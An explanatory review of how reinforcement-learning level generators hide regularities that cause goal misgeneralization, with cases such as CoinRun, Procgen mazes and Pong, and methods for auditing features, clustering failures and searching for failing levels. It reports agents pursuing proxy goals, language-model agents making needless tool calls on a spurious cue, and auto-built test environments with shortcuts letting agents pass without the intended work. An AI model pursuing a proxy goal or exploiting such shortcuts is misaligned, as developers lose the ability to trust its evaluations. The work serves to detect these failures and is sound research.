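# Finding unintended regularities in level generators that no one thought to test

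## What a hidden regularity is, and why checking named features misses it

A level generator is a program that turns random numbers into training levels for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A level is one instance of the task the agent practises, such as a maze with a piece of cheese in it or a stretch of a platform game. Game designers call the technique procedural generation, meaning that rules produce the levels instead of a person drawing each one. *DiscoGen* (2026), a paper on generating research tasks for machine learning, describes the usual arrangement, in which a few configuration variables fix each level and the agent trains on a distribution of levels instead of a fixed set.

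Researchers began using level generators because agents memorise levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games. In one experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order seemed to make good progress, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the games. Agents needed up to 10,000 different levels before their scores on new levels matched their training scores.

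Random levels prevent that kind of memorisation, but they can still lack variety in some particular respect, even when the generator's range (the set of all levels its current code can produce) contains billions of levels. If the code always puts the reward beside a wall, the agent will never see a level with the reward anywhere else, however many levels it sees. A hidden regularity is a property of the generated levels that predicts the rewarded goal but is not part of the intended task and is not on anyone's list of things to test. The feature in a level that lets an agent use the regularity, here the wall, is called a cue.

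An agent that relies on a cue may acquire a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal on training levels but not on all others. Where the regularity no longer holds, the agent may keep all its skill but use it to pursue the proxy goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that it can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. Training selects a network that scores well on the training data, but several networks may score equally well there and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. One of their examples came from an agent that nobody had designed to show the problem. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training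 a partner bot walked the correct order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that walked a wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering skilfully around the obstacles while collecting one penalty after another.

The same thing happens outside reinforcement learning, where researchers call it shortcut learning. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a model that has found a predictive feature may rely on it entirely, even if the feature is an accident of the dataset.

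### CoinRun

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels that researchers at OpenAI released in 2018 to counter memorisation. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) used it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not met before. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Only the coin gives reward. Each level is generated from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice in it. There are about four billion seeds, and the agents given the most levels trained on roughly two million each. With one of the network designs, these agents solved 98.3% of new levels and 98.1% of training levels, so they did no worse on levels they had not met.

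An agent that goes for the coin could earn that score, and so could one that runs right until the level ends. The two do the same thing and earn the same reward on every level the generator can produce, so testing on more seeds would not have told them apart.

What did tell them apart was moving the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still navigated competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. (A further experiment favoured "move right" over "move to the wall" as the description of what they had learned.)

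Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and larger shares reduced it further. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level reached it more often than that, so they were probably slightly drawn to it.

Their maze experiment is less reassuring. In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers kept the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and afterwards the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese anywhere within a region at that corner during training and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed completely at random, but they kept using location as a proxy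 until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was already an imperfect guide during training.

### How an audit of named features works

A team can audit its generator by listing features that might reveal the goal, such as the goal's position on the screen, its colour, its distance from the start, and the colour of the walls. For each feature, the team draws a large sample of levels and measures how well the feature predicts the goal, for instance by counting how often the rule "the goal is in the right-hand third" is true. A strong prediction means only that the agent could use the feature. To test whether it does, the team builds pairs of levels that differ only in that feature and compares the agent's behaviour across each pair.

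Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, ran the paired test on language-model agents that could call either a web search or a Python interpreter. The training set held 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The researchers attached a meaningless cue to the factual questions, in one case a tag that looked like a label from a web index. Then they gave the trained agent new mathematics problems, for which a web search is no use, each once with the cue and once without it, and subtracted:

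effect of the cue = share of problems with a search call when the cue is present − share when it is absent

On a set of school-level problems, the web-index tag raised the share by 39.2 percentage points, from 0.9% to 40.1%. The effect was 1.4 points in an agent trained without the cue. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so anyone who looked only at the final answers would have noticed very little.

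This is a good test for a single named cue, though each figure rests on one training run. A negative result is harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues attached programming-themed cues to the mathematics problems instead, the agents did not develop a comparable habit of calling Python on factual questions. They link this to competence, since the agents had become much better at the factual questions during training but had barely improved at mathematics. If they are right, a feature that passes the audit with today's agent may fail it with a better agent trained on the same data.

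The Atari game Pong shows that a cue can go unnoticed for a long time even when it is visible. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, because the game needed an opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) calls the resulting correlation between the heights of paddle and ball "quasi perfect". Agents learn to locate the ball by looking at the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that completely outplays the opponent in the normal game but cannot return the ball once the opponent is invisible. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choices, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that understood the game.

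The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for this research, dates from 2013, so people had been training agents on Pong for about a decade by then. Even when a test targets the right feature, its results need careful interpretation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses a version of Pong in which the opponent freezes after returning the ball, and warns that a drop in score might reflect a general inability to adapt to changes rather than reliance on the paddle.

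### What a list leaves out

The audit starts from a list that people write, so a feature goes untested until someone thinks of it. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers on the 2022 paper, thought of the CoinRun demonstration, and Evan Hubinger had the idea for the maze experiment. Matthew Barnett suggested another of the paper's games, in which agents trained with few keys and many chests kept hoarding keys when keys were plentiful. *HackAtari* (2024) offers 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and someone had to think of each variation.

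Testing only the features that seem most likely to matter is also risky, because intuition about which features agents learn to follow is unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which had the right colour but the wrong shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to rely more on shape than on colour. They also found that a goal from an early stage of training could persist through a later stage with a different goal, so the features to test may have to include those of levels the agent no longer trains on.

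Including combinations makes the list of things to check much longer. Twenty yes-or-no features give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million possible subsets. Checking each feature alone can miss a regularity that depends on a pair. For example, a generator might pick red or blue at random for the walls and, independently, for the floor, then put the goal on the left if the colours match and on the right if they don't. Neither colour alone predicts the side of the goal better than a coin toss, but the two together predict it every time.

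Other regularities are by-products of the generator's algorithm, and they are easy to miss because nobody chose them as features. Cobbe and colleagues document several in their appendix on the Procgen games. In CaveFlyer and Jumper, the standard generator prunes paths that do not lead to the goal, so the existence of a passage is evidence about where the goal lies. In Leaper, a game of crossing roads and rivers, the number of road lanes correlates with the number of water lanes. In Climber, the last platform always holds a star, while each of the others holds one only with a fixed probability. Each of these rules has an innocent purpose or none at all, and agents may or may not exploit them. The designers knew about these rules and wrote them down, but any sizeable generator presumably has others that its designers could not name.

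Some regularities come from outside the layout, such as from the length of an episode, which few people would think to put on a list of level features. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so shields are worth having then. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes and then played for 200 steps kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes another source. As an agent settles into a routine, it keeps meeting the same situations, and features that are uninformative in general become predictive along the path it usually takes. This isn't strictly a hidden regularity in the generator, since another agent on the same levels might never meet it, but it can cause the same kind of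 failure.

### Distinguishing levels

The trouble a regularity causes, and how one might find it, depend on whether it has exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less true reward than pursuing the intended goal. In CoinRun, that would be a level with the coin halfway along, on a ledge that an agent running right passes by. On a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly also does everything the intended goal requires. The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of the generator's levels that are distinguishing.

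The share α depends on both the generator and the proxy goal. For the original CoinRun generator, α is zero for the goal "run right" and close to one for "stay where you are", which is why no successful agent learns the second goal.

When α is zero, the regularity is perfect. Training never penalises the proxy goal, and no test on levels from the same generator can expose it, however large the test. When α is small but above zero, the regularity is near-perfect, and the generator occasionally produces a level that contradicts it. Such levels can correct the agent during training and expose the proxy goal during testing.

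The share of exceptions needed to correct an agent varies a good deal. In CoinRun, 2% helped a lot, and that was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games of their own. With ordinary training on random levels, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy goal until α reached about 10%, while in the third 1% was enough to correct them. Yang and colleagues varied how reliably one of their cues was paired with the search tool. With 20% exceptions, the cue still raised needless searches by 11.7 points on the harder mathematics problems, but with 30% the effect was gone. These percentages measure slightly different things, so a threshold from one system shouldn't be applied to another. But an agent can evidently still learn the wrong goal from a regularity that has a fair number of exceptions.

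The size of the exceptions matters as well as their number, which may explain the stubborn mice in the maze with the growing region. When the cheese lies two cells from the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around loses only a few steps and still gets its reward. Such a level breaks the rule "the cheese is in the corner" but barely distinguishes a mouse that seeks the corner from one that seeks the cheese.

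### The farthest-cell maze

The following example is invented, and it has the advantage that everything about it is known. A team wants an agent that walks to a green marker in a maze. Its level generator carves the corridors, puts the agent in a random cell, and then searches outward from that cell, step by step, to make sure that a path leads to every other cell. The programmer still needs a place for the marker and uses the last cell that the search arrived at. That seems sensible, since the cell is certainly reachable and will not be right next to the start. It is also, always, the cell farthest from the start, counting steps along the corridors. (Suppose for simplicity that every maze has only one such cell.)

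The agent sees the whole maze from above. It has learned the proxy goal "go to the farthest cell", using the layout of the corridors as its cue, and it ignores the green marker. The team tests the agent on 3,000 new levels, and it reaches the marker on 2,940 of them, or 98%. On the other 60, it takes a wrong turn and runs out of time.

The team also audits a list of features: the quadrant in which the marker lies, the size of the maze, the colour of the walls and the straight-line distance from start to marker. The quadrant predicts little, because the start is random. The straight-line distance tends to be large, which the team attributes to the programmer wanting levels that are not too easy. To vary the features, the team sorts generated levels into groups, with the marker on the left or right, or at a short or long straight-line distance. The agent does about equally well in all of them,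 because the marker is in the farthest cell in every group. A maze with the marker in a nearer cell would reveal the agent's proxy goal at once, but the generator cannot make one. For this proxy goal α is zero, so testing on three million new levels would be no better than testing on 3,000.

Suppose instead that an old branch of the code, which runs once in a thousand levels, puts the marker in some other cell, so that α is 0.1%. The chance that a test of N levels contains no distinguishing level is (1 − α)^N, which is about 5% for 3,000 levels. A test of that size contains three on average, but three lower the success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, and they are mixed in with about 60 mazes on which the agent merely got lost. If the branch ran only once in ten thousand levels, the chance of seeing none would be about 74%.

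## Grouping an agent's failures to find shared causes

In the farthest-cell example, the team has 60 failed levels that nobody has looked at closely. A single failure may be bad luck, but a cause that affects many levels should produce many similar failures. In failure clustering, a program sorts failed episodes (an episode is one attempt at one level) into groups of similar ones, and a person or a language model then looks for a shared cause in each group. The advantage over an audit is that nobody has to name a suspicious feature beforehand.

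The team collects failed episodes, converts them into a form that a computer can compare, groups them, describes each group in words, and tests each description on new levels. The conversion matters a lot because the groups can only reflect properties that it preserves.

### Choosing what to compare

The simplest way to collect failures is to run the agent on fresh levels and keep every episode with a low true reward. A team can also search for levels where the agent fails, sometimes guided by a failure-predicting model that takes little compute to run, but then the collection no longer shows how common each kind of failure is. For each failure, the team stores the agent's moves and observations, along with the seed needed to rebuild the level.

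An episode's ending is a poor guide to what went wrong, since a timeout looks much the same whatever the cause. Some recent robotics systems therefore look for the step where the failure began. *Zetta ζ* (2026) compares each failed run with successful ones and picks the first step at which the robot's situation differs from that in the successful runs by more than a set amount. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) uses an error score that the robot's network produces at every step, and marks the point where the score first stays high for several steps in a row.

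Both ideas suit an agent that gets lost, but they suit goal misgeneralization less well, because an agent that pursues a proxy goal on a distinguishing level may move just as it does when it succeeds. For instance, the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere.

Level parameters, such as maze size and start position, are the easiest thing to compare. Comparing them can show that failures concentrate in one part of the generator's range. But they don't include what the agent did or any property that the code never stores as a variable. The farthest-cell generator, for example, has no variable recording that the marker is in the farthest cell.

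Trajectories, which record where the agent went, fill the first gap. Khanal and colleagues reduce each failure to six numbers: two for the position of the object the robot is handling, two for its orientation, one for how far into the episode the trouble began, and one for the distance between the robot's hand and the object. Their program tries dividing the failures into two to six groups and keeps the number of groups that separates them best. An expert then demonstrates the task from a starting position chosen to address one group.

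With 20 such demonstrations, the robots had the highest average success rate in all ten simulated settings, with one tie. When the researchers ignored the groups and always corrected the failure with the highest error score, success fell by 4.37 percentage points on average, though they tried this in only three settings. The groups were therefore useful, but Khanal and colleagues note that six geometric numbers can separate failures only when their cause shows up in the geometry. The numbers would not distinguish the failures of a robot that went for red objects because the rewarded ones had always been red.

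*RoboCoEvo* (2026) groups failures that stall at the same subtask after a similar sequence of events. For example, a two-armed robot may pick up something with each hand and then be unable to do anything else. A language-model agent writes a small detector program for each group that can search other episodes for the same pattern.

A learned embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, a text or an episode, so that inputs the network treats as similar get similar lists. Embeddings can pick up resemblances that no one has defined, including colours and textures. However, the network's training determines what counts as similar. An embedding from a general image model might put two mazes together because their walls form similar patterns, even if the markers are in quite different places relative to the start. The numbers are also unlabelled, so someone still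 has to look at a group and guess what its members have in common.

### Written explanations of robot failures

The remaining option is to have a model describe what seems to have gone wrong in each failure and then compare the descriptions. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) does this with video. The program starts at the frame where the failure occurs and moves outwards, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A model that handles both images and text explains the failure from these frames. A language model sorts the explanations into categories several times, with differently worded instructions each time, then merges the results into one list.

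Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a collection of robot failures in kitchen tasks for which experts had already defined eight categories. According to a language model used as a judge, the method's explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of those filmed with a real robot. Similarity ratings, also from a language model, showed that the merged list covered all eight expert categories, while a standard method for finding topics in text scored 0.625 out of 1 for coverage. If a quarter or more of the explanations are wrong, some failures will be grouped under causes they don't have. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model may produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

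They also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, where the categories resembled an official American classification of crashes. Another test used a simulated robot that kept colliding with things in an office. The office groups included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps, and several matched causes that earlier researchers had found by hand. The groups look sensible, but all these comparisons test whether the method recovers categories that people already had, so they are weak evidence that it can find a cause nobody had thought of.

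A retraining experiment with the office robot tested the groups without relying on an existing list. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in the areas of the office that looked risky based on the groups, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the office lowered it only to 34%. The groups evidently showed where the robot needed practice, but this result doesn't confirm their written explanations of why it failed, since practice beside featureless walls could help even if the explanation were wrong.

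### ProbeAgent

These robotics studies mostly leave out a direct test of the explanation. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one in *ProbeAgent* for language-model agents, which edit code, fill in spreadsheets or handle customer requests. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that supplies the model with context and decides when a run ends. They examined 22 such combinations, starting with 14 tasks from 10 existing benchmarks and generating new test environments from them.

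Each environment comes with an instruction, a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution. Before using an environment, the system confirms that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model, which can read the files but not change them, then looks for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers. In 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed it. The most common defect, present in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent succeed without doing the intended work. These shortcuts show that automatically built tests can contain unintended regularities of their own. Some defects also survived the review. When the researchers inspected 20 accepted environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

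When an agent fails, a language model writes an explanation with four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and what the agent should have done. For example, if an agent computes a total but stops without saving the report, the suspected trigger is the requirement to deliver a file after a computation. The system then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger and change the rest. A spreadsheet analysis might become a database query whose result the agent must also save. The system runs the same agent on the siblings, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs. An error that occurs in several runs of one sibling counts once.

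Huang and colleagues proposed 239 explanations in this experiment and had the budget to start sibling tests for 119 of them.

| Outcome of the sibling tests | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 siblings, error in two thirds or more | Recurring agent behaviour | 20 |
| At least 3 siblings, error in some but under two thirds | Weak | 26 |
| At least 3 siblings, error in none | Specific to the task | 48 |
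| Fewer than 3 siblings tested | Unverified | 25 |

Only 20 of the 119 explanations passed, and 48 failed outright even though a capable model had found each of them convincing. This is a good reason to test explanations. The rule is also fairly lenient. With three runs per sibling, an agent that made the error in 30% of its runs would make it at least once in 66% of siblings, and would have about a 73% chance of making it in at least two siblings out of three.

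A larger gap is that the rule includes no tasks without the trigger. An agent that never saves files would pass whatever trigger the explanation named. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their tool-calling agents with the cue present and then absent, and there is no obvious reason why sibling tasks could not be paired the same way.

The grouping works on the text of the explanations. The system converts each into an embedding and subtracts the average of all the embeddings, which removes what every description of an agent's failure has in common. It links pairs that are very similar, leaves apart those that are very different, and asks a language model about close neighbours in between. Links alone would be a problem, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even when A and C have little in common. A group of two or more failures therefore has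 to satisfy a further condition:

average similarity between members − highest similarity between any member and any outsider ≥ 0.02

If a group does not satisfy the condition, the system cuts the weakest links until the group splits, then checks each piece the same way. In an experiment with 961 failures and a stricter margin of 0.05, dropping the condition reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

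A language model then writes a description of each group, which must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 347 environments. These formed 565 groups, 536 of which received a description that met the requirement. To check the descriptions, two people judged whether they fit a set of 30 failures. They saw each failure once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives.

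These figures support the claim that the descriptions fit the failures, but they don't establish that the descriptions identify the causes. The sibling tests are meant to check that, and 404 of the 565 groups have no sibling test connected with them. Also, 361 groups contain only one failure, so their descriptions may be accurate and specific but don't yet identify a shared cause.

### What grouping would find in the maze

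For the farthest-cell maze, the problem starts at the first step, because the regularity is perfect and so caused none of the 60 failures. ProbeAgent would not necessarily do better, since it starts from tasks that the agent failed on a first trial and therefore excludes any task the agent solved for the wrong reason.

The team can still group its 60 failures, all timeouts in long mazes, and the result will look informative. Grouping by level parameters gives "large mazes with many junctions", and grouping by trajectory gives "wrong turn early on" and perhaps "wrong turn near the end". A language model's summary of the episodes is that the agent gets lost in long corridors. Sibling tests would probably confirm this, because the agent will also run out of time in many new long mazes with different wall colours and starting cells. "Gets lost in long mazes" may well then qualify as recurring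 behaviour.

All of that is correct, but it directs the team away from the cue. The natural remedy is more training on long mazes, which might raise the success rate from 98% to 99.5%. The agent would then be better at reaching the farthest cell, and the team would have 15 failures per 3,000 levels to study instead of 60. Khanal and colleagues had a similar shortage after their robot improved, with too few failures in each round to group.

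Agents fail more often on hard levels, so their failures tend to have difficulty in common. In the maze data, comparing failures with successes would show that the marker tends to be especially far away in the failures. This is a faint clue, but people would read it as an explanation of why those levels are hard.

When a regularity is only near-perfect, its rare exceptions can cause failures that reveal it. With the old branch of code that misplaces one marker in a thousand, the test would include about three levels in which the agent walks quickly to the farthest cell, stands there and runs out of time. A trajectory record distinguishes these from the 60 in which the agent is still wandering at the end. But three failures may be too few for a clustering program to group. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, uses one that treats isolated failures as noise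 and has a default minimum group size of ten. The team would have to run 10,000 levels to expect ten failures of this kind, and would also get about 200 ordinary timeouts.

*PEARL* also discards a group of failures if the same behaviour appears among the successes, on the reasonable assumption that this behaviour did not cause the failures. This filter helps with most faults, but here it would remove the evidence of goal misgeneralization, because the agent succeeds on all the other levels by walking straight to the farthest cell.

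Even if the three failures end up in one group, someone has to describe it using the concepts they have available. In DISEIL the causes come from a fixed vocabulary, so a cause outside it will get the nearest available label. Free text is more flexible. Huang and colleagues compared their groups with a scheme of eight fixed categories and found that failures labelled "incomplete" were spread over 163 of the groups. But a language model given pictures of three mazes would still have to identify that the agent stopped in the cell farthest from the start by shortest path. It can easily express this pattern, but it has to measure path lengths to find it, and Khanal and colleagues kept the geometry away from their language models because such models judge distances in images poorly. The model seems more likely to write "The agent stops in a dead end far from the marker", which is true of all three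 failures but would lead the team to look for a problem with dead ends.

### Grouping successes

A perfect regularity leaves traces only in successful episodes, so one might group those instead of failures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did roughly this in an early demonstration, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using a classifier that recognised horses in photographs with high accuracy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) For each horse photograph, they computed an explanation map, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels according to how much each mattered. They shrank the maps to a common size and grouped them by similarity. The method also indicates roughly how many clearly separate groups there are.

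The researchers found that the classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

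Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag while looking at individual maps, so grouping the maps only confirmed it. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that grouping can reveal something new. A second classifier needed square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of pictures that were not square. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the classifier had come to rely on it. People had inspected the maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this, and only grouping the maps revealed it. Changing how the borders were filled then strongly affected the classifier's output.

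The tag was easy to isolate partly because most horse photographs lacked it, so the maps fell into distinct groups. The same is true of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which planted a cue by colouring half of a set of handwritten zeros red before applying the method. In the farthest-cell maze, every level contains the cue and the agent uses it every time, so there would be no second group to compare with. A person could still look at the maps directly, but the maps would presumably highlight the corridors and be as unhelpful as those for Pong.

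Unlike a photograph classifier, an agent also leaves a record of its actions. Dar (2026) describes *Taxi*, a system for monitoring language-model agents. It embeds every step of every run, regardless of how the run ended, then clusters the steps and has a language model name each cluster from a few examples. Each run becomes a sequence of named clusters, and an engineer can look for common and odd sequences. Dar wants to catch problems that never raise an error, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions or repeats a needless step in thousands of runs. This would help detect a proxy goal if the agent did something visibly strange before succeeding.

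The maze agent does nothing strange. If the team groups its 2,940 successful routes, it gets groups of short and long routes, and of routes with many and few turns, but the marker is in the farthest cell in every group. Grouping shows how episodes differ, so it doesn't reveal a regularity that they all share.

Comparing the routes with something outside the collection would be more useful. For each maze, the team could pick a random cell and compute the shortest path to it from the start. If the generator placed markers at random, the path to the marker would be the longer of the two about half the time. Here it is at least as long in all 2,940 mazes, which is much harder to dismiss than a general tendency for markers to be far away. The team would have to think of comparing path lengths, but could do so without suspecting that the generator puts the marker in the farthest cell.

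This comparison would expose the regularity in the generator, but it doesn't use the agent, since it also works on levels no agent has played. The successful routes can't show whether the agent follows the marker or the corridors, because both lead to the same cell.

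## Searching for levels on which the agent fails

Grouping needs failures to work on, and a well-trained agent produces few of them on randomly drawn levels. If an agent fails on a fraction p of the generator's levels, a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure has to test N random levels, where

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

At one failure in 10,000 levels, that is about 30,000 levels.

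Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a more extreme case. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, with a different starting pose in each episode. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training had taken. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. 36 of them never fell during random testing, so the researchers could not use the results to choose among them.

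A level search, which optimizes over levels, is a more direct way to find failures. A program proposes levels, measures or predicts how badly the trained agent does on them, and uses the results to choose further levels. The agent stays the same throughout.

### Seeds, parameters and layouts

The simplest way for the program to describe a level is by its seed. Every seed produces a level within the generator's range, so nobody has to check that the level is legitimate. But neighbouring seeds usually produce unrelated levels, so a failure at seed 5,000 doesn't help predict what happens at seed 5,001. The program can only generate many levels and pick out promising ones.

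Generator parameters allow a more gradual search. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses a parking task in which 24 numbers describe a level, giving the target space, the car's heading and position, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. Changing one number slightly gives a similar level, so the program can start from a level that the agent does poorly on and make it slightly harder. It rejects changes that break the rules for valid levels, such as putting a parked car in the target space. This keeps the search within the generator's range, but the program can't vary anything that isn't a parameter.

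The third option is to describe the full layout, cell by cell. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind did an early search of this kind in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They asked whether training levels might contain biases that good average scores conceal. Their agents saw a 3D maze in first person and had to find a goal, which they did about as well as people on average. The researchers then optimized the structure of the maze to make the agents fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) explains that the search directly minimized the agent's expected reward without using derivatives, so it needed only the agent's scores and no access to the inside of the network.

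The search found mazes on which the agents completely failed to reach the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. Random sampling almost never produces such mazes. Mazes that defeated one agent also tended to defeat others, including agents with very different network architectures. But Biagiola and Tonella point out that the search modified generated mazes into ones the training generator could not have produced. Some of the failures may therefore have been impossible during training, and random sampling could never have found those.

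### Failure, low return and regret

The program also needs a quantity to maximize. A yes-or-no measure of failure gives the search little direction, because a level on which the agent nearly failed gets the same score as one on which it succeeded easily.

The return, which is the total reward in an episode, often varies more smoothly, so a program can search for levels with a low return. But some levels have a low return for every agent. If the search can move walls, it can enclose the goal, and no other maze will score lower. Impossible levels also occur without any search. *AMAGO* (2023) describes random mazes whose layout and goal positions can make it impossible to finish within a fixed time limit. The researchers ran a solver on the mazes and used its results to choose safe limits of 400 steps for mazes of 15 by 15 cells and 1,000 for 30 by 30.

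Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best that any agent could do:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), V is the expected return, and π′ ranges over all possible policies. Suppose the agent from the farthest-cell example earns 1 for reaching the marker, minus 0.002 for every step, and nothing if it runs out of time. Four invented levels show how regret differs from return.

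| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker 200 steps away, agent walks straight to it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Marker 100 steps away, agent gets lost | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Marker 10 steps away, agent walks to the farthest cell and stays there | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

In a search for low return, the first, third and fourth levels count as equally good finds. Searching for high regret instead rules out the impossible maze and puts the distinguishing level first, which is one reason Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use regret to choose training levels.

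To calculate regret, a team has to know or estimate the best possible return on a level. A shortest-path algorithm can compute it exactly for a maze, but nobody knows it for a driving simulator, so the team would have to estimate it from the scores of other agents. If those agents have all learned the same proxy goal, the estimate will be too low on the levels where pursuing that goal fails. In the fourth maze, they would all walk to the farthest cell and earn nothing, so the estimated regret would be zero.

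Some researchers search for any level on which the agent fails and check afterwards that the levels were solvable. Biagiola and Tonella continued training their agents on the failing levels the searches had found, and the agents learned to solve them. This check rules out impossible levels but doesn't rank the solvable ones.

### Predicting failures without running the agent

Running the agent usually takes up most of the search time, so Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, which software testers would call a surrogate model, to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training examples for this network, so the researchers used failures they had recorded while the agent was still training and weaker. To find a failure, their program draws many levels from the generator, runs the agent only on the one with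 the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats with a fresh batch until the agent fails.

For the median humanoid, finding a failure with the predictor took 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing. The time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving task with generated tracks, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the median fell from 1,000 episodes to 5. Repeating the starting conditions of past failures also often worked better than random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle every start that had once made it fall and could still fall from others.

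Biagiola and Tonella kept the predictor but replaced the random batches with a step-by-step search. In hill climbing, the program makes several variations of a level, keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and then varies that one. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of levels and recombines parts of the best ones. The most successful versions started from levels where the agent had failed in training, and chose which parameter to change by computing which one most affected the prediction.

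The researchers tested agents on parking, humanoid walking and driving along a track. Each method proposed 100 levels, and the failure counts are averages over ten runs. Random levels produced about one failure in each task. Uesato and colleagues' method found 13 failures in parking, 1 in walking and 5 in driving. The best hill-climbing version found 13, 3 and 11, and the best genetic version found 27, 4 and 42.

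The predictors behind these results were not very accurate. In parking, only 24% of the held-out levels that the predictor marked as failures were actual failures, and it missed 83% of the actual failures. A search can evidently work even when the predictor guiding it is only roughly right.

Both methods also assume that the weaker agents failed in ways related to the finished agent's failures, which is a more serious limitation for finding hidden regularities. The assumption seems reasonable for falling over or hitting walls. But if a regularity holds in every generated level, the proxy goal caused none of the recorded failures, so the predictor can only learn what makes a level hard for a half-trained agent.

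### Keeping the finds diverse

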